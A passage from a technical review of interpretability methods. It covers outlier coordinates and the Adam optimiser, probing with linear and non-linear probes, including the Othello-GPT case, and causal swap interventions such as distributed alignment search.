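Mixing two features gives 6.5, and mixing a hundred gives 3.07, which is hard to tell from a Gaussian.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the features' values might be Gaussian. The test can also miss sparse features. If the total probability in the example is p instead of 0.1, the kurtosis on the features' own axes is 1/p. With p = 1/3, it is exactly 3, even though each neuron represents exactly one feature.

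We can learn little about concepts from a high kurtosis, because a single constant coordinate can produce one. For example, if 1,279 coordinates are drawn from a standard Gaussian, adding one that is always 20 raises the kurtosis to about 74. A high kurtosis also doesn't show that the same coordinate is extreme throughout the network. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore measures persistence separately, as the fraction of layers in which a given coordinate is the largest outlier.

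### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah followed up Tim Dettmers's discovery that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Large features are expected, but a feature in a random direction should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so something had to be aligning these features with the axes.

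They found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in the test text. The kurtosis was far above 3 but dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the heavy tails. It rescales the activation vector before each block, and it depends on the axes in two ways, since it subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a version that skips the subtraction and uses one scale for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

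Finite precision was another possible reason for individual coordinates to have a special role. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so a model might do better to keep features of different sizes in different coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the weights of the trained model with the modified normalisation, its loss changed much less than it varied between training runs with different random starts.

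To test the effect of precision during training as well, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both performed as well as the ordinary model, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. In the first model, all layers shared one rotation, and the vectors had heavy tails again when rotated into the layers' coordinates. In the second, each layer had its own rotation, and the tails in the layers' coordinates were only slightly heavy. So the outliers seem to depend on many layers working in the same coordinates.

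That left Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam divides each entry by its own size, so both weights move equally far, along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves straight along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, while plain gradient descent follows the gradient either way. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but said that they had not proved it.

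In a follow-up, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0 throughout, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. For this small model, the choice of optimiser clearly determined whether the excess kurtosis became large.

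In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) shows the same dependence inside attention modules. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of their query and key coordinates. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent, apart from rounding errors, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. The axes also seem to help Adam. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well when the space of weights is randomly rotated.

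In larger models, however, replacing Adam is not enough. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and measured an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam. Using Muon, an optimiser that doesn't favour any particular basis, for everything except the word embeddings reduced it only to 1,575. Using Muon for the embeddings too lowered it to 361. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with single-scale normalisation and extra learned matrices next to the embeddings.

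He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute outlier features to a combination of causes. They compute the typical size of each neuron's activations across inputs, then a kurtosis of those sizes over neurons, which is 1 if all the sizes are equal. A standard 125-million-parameter model trained with Adam scored 61.4. Switching to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, lowered the score to 5.1. Keeping Adam but redesigning the blocks to work without the usual normalisation layers gave 12.0, and both changes together gave 1.2.

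### Large coordinates with little to say

Removing normalisation can help even if Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's earlier result, which seemed to rule it out as the cause of outliers, is correct, because they only replaced one normalisation with another. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why any normalisation might encourage outliers. Normalisation divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size, so one huge coordinate makes all the others smaller. For example, if a vector has 1,024 coordinates of size 1, raising one of them to 64 shrinks the rest to 0.45 after normalisation. A network can use such a coordinate to control the size of the others.

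Qiu and colleagues found coordinates that were large for nearly all tokens, whatever the text. In one model, the learned scale applied to such a coordinate after normalisation was as low as 0.004, while most others were near 1, so the coordinate itself contributed little. When they gave a model an explicit gate for rescaling activations, its largest activation dropped from 2,800 to 430 and its loss improved slightly, even though they still used Adam. Capping activations without providing another way to rescale them did harm. A cap of 100 made training break down in a standard model, though attention caused most of the trouble. In a model with gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

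*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tested the effect of removing such a coordinate from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, was originally 15.66. Deleting the dominant coordinate from the input to the layers that mix information between tokens raised perplexity to 448.70, but replacing the coordinate with its average over tokens raised it only to 16.89. The model therefore depends heavily on the coordinate being large, but hardly at all on how it varies from token to token. A researcher who ranked coordinates by the damage from deleting them would put this one near the top, and might then look for a concept it represents without finding one.

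Contrary to Qiu and colleagues, *S2D* (2026) argues that the extreme magnitudes are preventable artefacts of the optimiser. Part of its evidence is that outliers disappear in a rotated basis without loss of performance. But the large vector is still there after rotation, spread over many coordinates, so this shows only that it need not lie along an axis. The findings are compatible if normalisation makes one very large direction useful to networks, while Adam and other operations that treat coordinates separately align that direction with an axis. Nobody has tested this combined explanation directly.

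### Neurons compared with random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) argued that individual neurons in image classifiers are no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Researchers had been interpreting neurons by looking at the images that activate them most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in a late layer and found the results just as meaningful. They concluded that information is in the whole space rather than in individual neurons.

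In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement by eye with a count. They compared the image regions where a neuron was active with regions that people had labelled with a concept, and counted how many different concepts had a matching neuron. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts. A rotation destroys no information, and a linear probe could do equally well before and after it, so the drop must come from the choice of axes.

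The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they rely on different tests. The few images that activate a direction most strongly will have something in common for almost any direction, whereas Bau and colleagues required a match with a fixed list of labels across a whole dataset. Their evidence is better, and it agrees with the symmetry argument, since AlexNet applies a ReLU to each neuron in that layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports that single neurons matched most concepts better than the best axes of a randomly rotated basis. But this comparison was with random directions, and a direction fitted to a concept might match it better than either.

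Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tests for alignment without labels. The method takes two directions that the network's design might favour, such as two neuron axes, and sweeps a cone through a full circle in the plane they span. It records the share of activation vectors inside the cone at every angle, and repeats this for every pair of directions. If activations gather around these directions, the share rises as the cone approaches one of them and falls as it moves away. In one experiment, the cone included every vector within about 26 degrees of its centre (a cosine of at least 0.9).

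Bird applied the method to small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Bird trained them with gradient descent and momentum, used no normalisation, and designed activation functions that acted along axes other than the neurons. One network had 24 neurons and 48 favoured directions. After training, but not before, the activations clustered around the directions the activation function favoured rather than the neuron axes. An activation function can therefore align representations without Adam. The experiment by Caples and Neuhaus shows that Adam can also align them in the residual stream, where no activation function acts.

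Bird warns that clustering suggests single-concept neurons but does not prove they exist. The two-neuron codes from the first section show why. In the rotated code, all four points lie exactly on the axes, so the cone would measure perfect alignment, yet neither neuron holds *a* or *b*. In the neuron code, where each neuron holds one concept, the points lie halfway between the axes. Bird counts both patterns as signs that the axes matter. Looking for single-concept neurons requires splitting the data by concept, and Bird did find some this way.

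### What each result licenses

If any of these tests gives a positive result, we can conclude that the axes are not arbitrary at that place in that network. Describing the activations neuron by neuron may then reveal something that a rotated description would hide. But a positive result doesn't show that any neuron represents a concept. That claim needs evidence about a particular neuron and a particular concept, including evidence that later layers use the neuron for that concept. We can test for this use with a swap intervention with the identity map.

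A negative result supports even weaker conclusions. Perfectly aligned features can still give a kurtosis of 3 at some levels of sparsity, and the cone can miss alignment if many neurons are active at once. The case against treating neurons as special is strongest when the architecture is symmetric at the point being tested, the optimiser is rotation-equivariant, and several different statistics show no sign of the neuron axes. Even then, other directions may be special. Guda (2026) took the direction of the token that a language model was about to predict and scrambled the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, which need not be neurons. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts.

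Neither kind of result is evidence about whether the code is linear. The neuron code and the product code from the first section consist of the same four points, (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), and differ only in which input goes with which point. If all four inputs are equally common, kurtosis and the Spotlight Resonance Method must give the same results for both codes, even though *a* has its own neuron in the neuron code and no weighted sum can recover it in the product code. A test that distinguishes them has to use the value of *a* for each input.

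## Comparing linear and non-linear probes

Probes use the concept's value for each input, so they can distinguish codes that consist of the same points but assign different values to them. Researchers collect activation vectors at one place in a network, label each vector with the concept's value, and train a linear probe and a more flexible probe on the same examples. The flexible probe is usually a small network with one hidden layer that computes softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)) from the activation vector h. Researchers then test both probes on held-out inputs. If the two do equally well, a weighted sum is enough to recover the concept. If only the flexible probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but apparently not in linear form.

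### Two probes on the product code

In the product code from the first section, the neurons hold h₁ = *ab* and h₂ = *b*. Suppose that all four inputs are equally common and that we train a linear probe for *a* by least squares. This means choosing w₁, w₂ and c to minimise the average of (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + c − *a*)². Over these four points, h₁ and h₂ average zero and are uncorrelated, so each weight is simply the average product of its neuron with *a*:

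w₁ = average of h₁*a* = average of *b* = 0

w₂ = average of h₂*a* = average of *ab* = 0

c = average of *a* = 0

The trained probe returns 0 for every input, which is no better than tossing a coin. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, gives the same zero weights. The sign of h₁ − h₂ + 1 is right on three of the four inputs, but neither method finds this rule because both minimise a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes. A trained linear probe can therefore be less accurate than the best linear rule.

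A probe that multiplies the two coordinates gets all four inputs right. So does an ordinary ReLU probe with two hidden units, because at these four points

*a* = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) − 1

In the neuron code, both the linear and the flexible probe are right every time, so the comparison does separate the two codes.

### The Othello network

The best-known use of this comparison concerns Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A player flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. It was given the names of the squares played, but not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. Memorising games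 can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, while non-linear probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the error was about 27% for linear probes and 25% for non-linear ones, so the hidden layer helped much more on the trained network. Li and colleagues also used gradient descent to edit the activations until the non-linear probe classified a disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They concluded that the network had a non-linear representation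 of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got right at four of the eight depths tested.

| Probe | Labels | First | Second | Fifth | Seventh |
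|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The linear colour probe may have learned almost nothing about colour, despite scoring 75%. The board starts with four discs and gains one with every move, so on average about half of the squares are empty over a game, and a linear probe can easily recognise empty squares. A probe that recognised them perfectly and guessed every disc's colour at random would also score about 75%.

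*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the network.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. To change a disc's owner, they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream at each layer. They then took the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the moves that it wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.10 mistakes, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. (Nothing guarantees that a probe's weights will work as a displacement, as the second section explained, but here they did.)

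### A non-linear code or the wrong concept

The Othello network resembles the product code, where *a* is a disc's colour, *b* is the colour about to move, and *ab* is whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". A linear probe can read *ab* but not *a*. The non-linear colour probe succeeded because it could combine ownership with whose turn it was, and the researchers mistook this combination for part of the network's own code.

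A gap between the probes may mean that the code is non-linear, or that the researcher probed for the wrong concept. Holding other variables fixed can help find a better concept. In the product code, h₁ equals *a* when *b* is always +1, so a linear probe for *a* trained on those examples works perfectly. A probe trained with *b* always −1 also works perfectly, but its weight has the opposite sign. A weight that changes sign with another variable suggests that the network stores the product of the two variables. In Othello, the colour and ownership labels coincide whenever black is about to move, so a linear colour probe trained only on those positions should do as well as the ownership probe.

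Relabelling could also let researchers avoid ever concluding that a code is non-linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is non-linear in distance but linear in squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Their case for "mine" and "yours" has support beyond the probe's accuracy. The rules treat the two players alike, some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, and editing ownership changes the predictions as expected. A relabelling with no such support would be much less convincing.

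### How much of the work the probe does

A flexible probe's success proves little by itself. With enough hidden units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so with enough training data such a probe can compute almost anything that the activations determine. It might succeed even on a layer that only copies the input. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for what the probe itself computes.

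Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can memorise. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

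| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its tiny advantage on the real tags is not evidence of a non-linear code. The gap was larger on a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe (linear in each of the two words' vectors) scored 89.0%, and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. But the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so its greater capacity to memorize might explain the whole gap.

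Control tasks don't establish how much selectivity is enough, and they need many more items than the probe can memorise. The product code, for example, has only four inputs, which can be labelled in 16 ways, and a linear probe can fit 14 of them. A probe that multiplies coordinates can fit all 16, so its selectivity for *a* is zero even though the code is non-linear in *a*.

The control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Linear probes were slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points) on ELMo's second layer than on its first, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection more generally. The representation can still help a probe predict random labels, because the activations encode the identity of the word that determines the label. The paper's own probing method looked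 the least selective on the control task, but another test had suggested the opposite.

Controls work better when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, which shows that they detected more than position.

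Because Pimentel and colleagues want probes to estimate mutual information, they reject the distinction between a probe that reads a concept and one that learns to compute it. They also object that Hewitt and Liang's criterion penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. In the product code, the activations contain exactly one bit of information about *a*. The trained linear probe gives both answers a probability of ½, so its estimate is zero bits, while a good flexible probe's estimate is one bit. But the neuron code also contains one bit about *a*, so we can use mutual information to check whether the information is there, but not to find out what form it takes.

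Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to extract a concept. Imagine a sender who has the activation vectors h₁, …, h_n and their labels y₁, …, y_n, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender can transmit a probe and then use its predictions to compress the labels. The total cost in bits is

L = (bits to describe the probe) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

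A second version of the method avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses it to compress the next block. A concept that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore has a short code.

One of Hewitt and Liang's flexible probes reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had a longer description length, at 267 kilobits compared with 163. Description length also changed less than accuracy did when Voita and Titov altered the probe's size or random seed.

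Description length gives a sensible answer for the product code. With the trained linear probe, 1,000 labels for *a* take 1,000 bits. The ReLU probe above needs seven weights, which take 112 bits at 16 bits each. If we scale up its output to make its predictions confident, the labels add almost nothing to this total, so the extra complexity is clearly worthwhile. However, *Pareto Probing* points out that the number of bits needed for the weights depends on a prior distribution that the researcher chooses, and a suitable choice can make a favoured probe look simple. The block version similarly depends on the choice of architecture and training method.

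*Pareto Probing* therefore recommends plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. Measures of complexity include the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix and the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. With only very simple probes, the best representation for some tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, gives each word its own coordinate and ignores context, because the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech. The full curve shows how complex a probe must be before it benefits from context. It doesn't determine which measure of complexity to use, or where on the curve a representation stops counting as linear.

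### A non-linear probe with no extra parameters

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to make the comparison fair by giving both probes the same number of parameters. They studied BERT, an early transformer language model, and asked whether distances between its activation vectors match distances in a sentence's grammatical tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path from one to the other. The linear probe learns a matrix B and predicts

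d_linear = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

The most successful non-linear version uses a radial basis function (RBF):

d_RBF² = 2 − 2 exp(−d_linear² / 2σ²)

An algorithm then rebuilds the tree by choosing the links that join all the words with the smallest total distance. The RBF probe found more of the correct links than the linear probe in all six languages tested. It found 62.8% in English, compared with 58.0% for the linear probe, and 57.0% in Tamil, compared with 48.5%. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

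The formula for d_RBF undermines this conclusion. For any fixed B, d_RBF increases whenever d_linear does, so the two distances put all pairs of words in the same order. The rebuilt tree depends only on that order, so putting the RBF probe's learned matrix into the linear probe would give exactly the same trees. The linear probe's lower score means that its training found a worse matrix for rebuilding trees.

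A likely reason is that d_RBF can never exceed √2, while words that aren't directly linked are at least 2 apart in the tree. The probe can't match those larger distances, so training mainly separates linked words from the rest. That would help with finding links but not with ranking longer distances, which fits the RBF probe having the best rank correlation in only two of the six languages. White and colleagues say this ceiling partly explains the difference between the two measures. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the non-linear probes and again found the RBF version more effective than the linear one on BERT. That result needs the same check before it can count as evidence for a non-linear code.

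White and colleagues also suggest why an RBF might suit BERT. If the transformed vectors all have length 1, the exponential in the formula is proportional to exp(Bhᵢ·Bhⱼ/σ²), which resembles how attention compares queries with keys. This suggests measuring how easy a concept is to extract by what the network can compute in its next step. By that standard, *a* is fairly accessible even in the product code, since a single MLP block with two neurons can extract it.

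### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

A linear probe can fail even when the researcher has chosen the right concept and the network stores it as a direction. Garg and colleagues describe each feature with two vectors. If feature j has strength zⱼ, it adds zⱼrⱼ to the activations, where rⱼ is its representation vector. A linear probe for feature i has a probe vector pᵢ and gives the reading

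pᵢ·h = zᵢ(pᵢ·rᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ(pᵢ·rⱼ)

The last sum is interference from the other features. It stays small if each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors.

Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, shows how interference can defeat every linear probe. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, with at most two active at once, and put feature 1 along the first axis. There are 16 possible inputs, which all give different points, so a non-linear probe can always tell which features are active. Four of the inputs are enough to rule out a linear probe for feature 1:

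| Active features | Activation vector | Feature 1 active? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | no |
| 2 and 5 | (0.62, 0) | no |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | yes |
| 1 and 4 | (0.19, −0.59) | yes |

The average of the last two points is (0.19, 0), which lies between the first two. A linear score that is positive for both "yes" inputs must be positive at that average, but one that is negative for both "no" inputs must be negative there, so no linear score can do both.

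More neurons reduce the interference. Besides the lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) given in the second section, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough for linear probes to read m features with at most k active. Their proof uses random directions and gives a definite number. If features have strengths between −1 and 1 and every reading must be within ε of the true value, then

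d ≈ 4k² ln(m) / ε²

neurons are enough. For a million features, ten active at once and an error below 0.5, this gives 4 × 100 × 13.8 / 0.25, or about 22,100 neurons. Doubling the number of features raises the figure by only 5%, but doubling the number active at once quadruples it. For comparison, the number that is enough for non-linear methods, of order k log(m/k), comes to about 115 times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

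The lower bound still applies to a linear probe with an added constant and ReLU, so it also applies to a single neuron in the next layer. A probe needs a hidden layer to avoid the bound.

These bounds are for the worst case, in which the probe must be accurate for every combination of active features. Typical interference is much smaller. In 2,048 dimensions, for example, ten overlaps between random directions typically add up to about 0.07. Interference could plausibly explain a small gap between linear and non-linear probes, but probably not a failure as complete as the linear colour probe's in Othello.

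### Readable but unused

A probe may find information that the network never uses. Even in Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could first read the whole board. Perhaps a nearly full board allows simpler ways to find a legal move. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network still used it to some extent.

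In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for unused concepts in small transformers trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network needs the type of the last bracket still open. They trained linear probes for depth (the number of open brackets) and for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. They then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream and measured accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

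Removing the depth directions made no difference in the harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 points, compared with 1.4 for a random position. Sharma and colleagues concluded that a network can make depth and distance readable without relying on them for its predictions.

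Their other results make this less clear. The distance probe was poor to begin with, since its predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true distances and were less accurate overall than always guessing the average. The depth probe was better, with a correlation of 0.67. More importantly, removing eight of the probes' directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. Sharma and colleagues accept that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions. The same directions can therefore seem unimportant in the residual stream and essential inside an attention module, so researchers who claim that a network ignores a concept have to specify where they intervened.

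## Swapping concepts with linear and non-linear maps

A probe reads a concept from a network's activations, while in a swap intervention researchers change the concept and check whether the output changes as predicted. To predict the change, they need a hypothesis about how the network uses the concept. In causal abstraction, the framework behind most swap experiments, this hypothesis is an algorithm, and the experiments test whether the network carries it out.

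### An algorithm as a hypothesis

The usual example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. AABB and ABCD are "yes", while AABC is "no". Psychologists use a version of the task to test abstract thought. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but other primates and pigeons have not.

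Sutter and colleagues consider three algorithms for this task:

- **Both equalities:** work out whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compare the two results.
- **Left equality:** work out whether the first pair matches, then do everything else in one step.
- **First item:** copy the first item into a variable, then compute the answer from that variable and the other three items.

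All three give the right answer on every input, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. They differ in what happens when we overwrite an intermediate variable. Let the base input be AABB and the source input be CCDE. If we copy the source's value of "the first pair matches" into the base, the answer stays "yes", because the first pair matches in both inputs. If we copy the source's first item instead, the base becomes CABB and the answer changes to "no".

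An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and overwriting that part always has the same effect on the output as overwriting the variable. In experiments, researchers usually test only swaps, which overwrite a part with values from other inputs.

Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network where it is easy to see which neurons hold a variable. Two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where the numbers x₁ and x₂ represent the first two items. Both neurons are zero if the items match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Together they hold the variable "the first pair matches", so we can swap that variable by copying the values of these two neurons. In trained networks, the part that holds a variable is seldom this easy to identify, and researchers have to search for it.

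### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced a method for this search called distributed alignment search (DAS). It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number k of coordinates that will hold the variable.
2. Choose a class of alignment maps and start with some map φ from that class.
3. Run the network on a base and a source up to the chosen layer, which gives the activation vectors h_b and h_s. Apply φ to both, replace the first k coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s), and apply φ⁻¹ to get a new activation vector h*.
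4. Run the remaining layers on h*. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer for the base when the chosen variable has the source's value.
5. Adjust φ by gradient descent so that the algorithm's answer becomes more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone. Repeat with many pairs.
6. On new pairs, measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

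For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. The answer is "yes" or "no", so an IIA of about 50% is no better than guessing.

The class of map chosen in step 2 determines which hypothesis the search can confirm. With the identity map, researchers search for neurons; with rotations, they search for linear subspaces; and with reversible networks, they allow non-linear codes. The identity map has nothing to train, so Sutter and colleagues chose neurons one at a time, always adding the one that reduced the error most. Some researchers use a broader class of linear maps than rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, allows any invertible matrix, which can also stretch and shear the space.

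Each layer of a reversible network splits the coordinates into two halves, u and v, and replaces u with u + F(v), where F is an ordinary small network. Subtracting F(v) undoes this step exactly, so the map is invertible however complicated F is. Stacking such layers and alternating which half is changed produces very flexible maps.

The number k also affects the result, because a larger k lets the map use more dimensions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models choose pronouns, points out that the standard method requires researchers to search for k by hand.

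DAS scores only the final output, and a low error counts as sufficient evidence that the swapped coordinates represent the variable. The method includes no separate check that they represent it in any recognisable way.

### Swapping *a* in the two-neuron network

The two-neuron codes from the first section show what each class of map can and cannot do. Suppose the later layers output both *a* and *b*, and we want to swap only *a*. In the neuron code, we copy the first neuron's value, so the identity map is enough.

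In the rotated code, the neurons hold (*a* − *b*)/√2 and (*a* + *b*)/√2. A base input with *a* = *b* = +1 has the vector (0, √2), and a source input with *a* = *b* = −1 has the vector (0, −√2). Swapping in the source's *a* should give *a* = −1 and *b* = +1, which is the vector (−√2, 0). Copying the first neuron changes nothing, because it is 0 in both inputs. Copying the second neuron, or both, gives the source's whole vector, so *b* changes along with *a*. The identity map therefore fails whichever neurons we choose.

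A rotation by 45 degrees works. The map ((h₁ + h₂)/√2, (h₂ − h₁)/√2) turns the base into (1, 1) and the source into (−1, −1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (−1, 1), and rotating back gives (−√2, 0), as required.

In the product code, the neurons hold *ab* and *b*. Suppose the later layers compute *b* from the sign of h₂ and *a* from the sign of h₁h₂. The table shows what should happen with three sources when the base is *a* = *b* = +1, with vector (1, 1).

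| Source | Source's vector | Correct result | Sign that h₁ needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = −1, *b* = +1 | (−1, +1) | *a* = −1, *b* = +1 | negative |
| *a* = −1, *b* = −1 | (+1, −1) | *a* = −1, *b* = +1 | negative |
| *a* = +1, *b* = −1 | (−1, −1) | *a* = +1, *b* = +1 | positive |

No rotation can meet all three requirements. With any linear map, the swap changes the base's vector by a linear function of the difference h_s − h_b. For the three sources in the table, these differences are (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (−2, −2). The third is the sum of the first two, so the third source must change h₁ by the sum of the changes from the first two. Since h₁ starts at 1, each of the first two sources has to lower it by more than 1 to make it negative. The third source, with *a* = +1 and *b* = −1, then lowers it by more than 2, which makes it negative when it should stay positive. The same argument rules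 out every invertible matrix. Across all 16 combinations of base and source, the best rotation gets 10 right, an IIA of 62.5%.

The map (h₁h₂, h₂) gets all 16 right, because it turns each of the four vectors into (*a*, *b*). With the source (+1, −1), for example, the base becomes (1, 1) and the source becomes (−1, −1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (−1, 1). On these four points the map is its own inverse. Applying it again gives (−1, 1), the correct vector for *a* = −1 and *b* = +1. (It is not invertible on the whole plane, since every point with h₂ = 0 goes to (0, 0), but we can define it differently away from the four points.)

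*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies the same change of coordinates, with bits instead of signs. Its example shows that an intervention can be simple in one code and complicated in another. To set *a* to +1 in the neuron code, we write +1 into the first neuron. In the product code, we have to copy h₂ into h₁, because *ab* equals *b* when *a* is +1, so the value we write depends on the current input.

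Zaghw and colleagues also prove that when each concept has its own block of coordinates, a change of coordinates is always safe if and only if it acts inside each block separately, possibly followed by a reordering of the coordinates. This result gives no reason to prefer linear maps, because a non-linear change within one block is safe and a rotation, which is linear, is unsafe if it mixes two blocks.

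### A map that does the network's work

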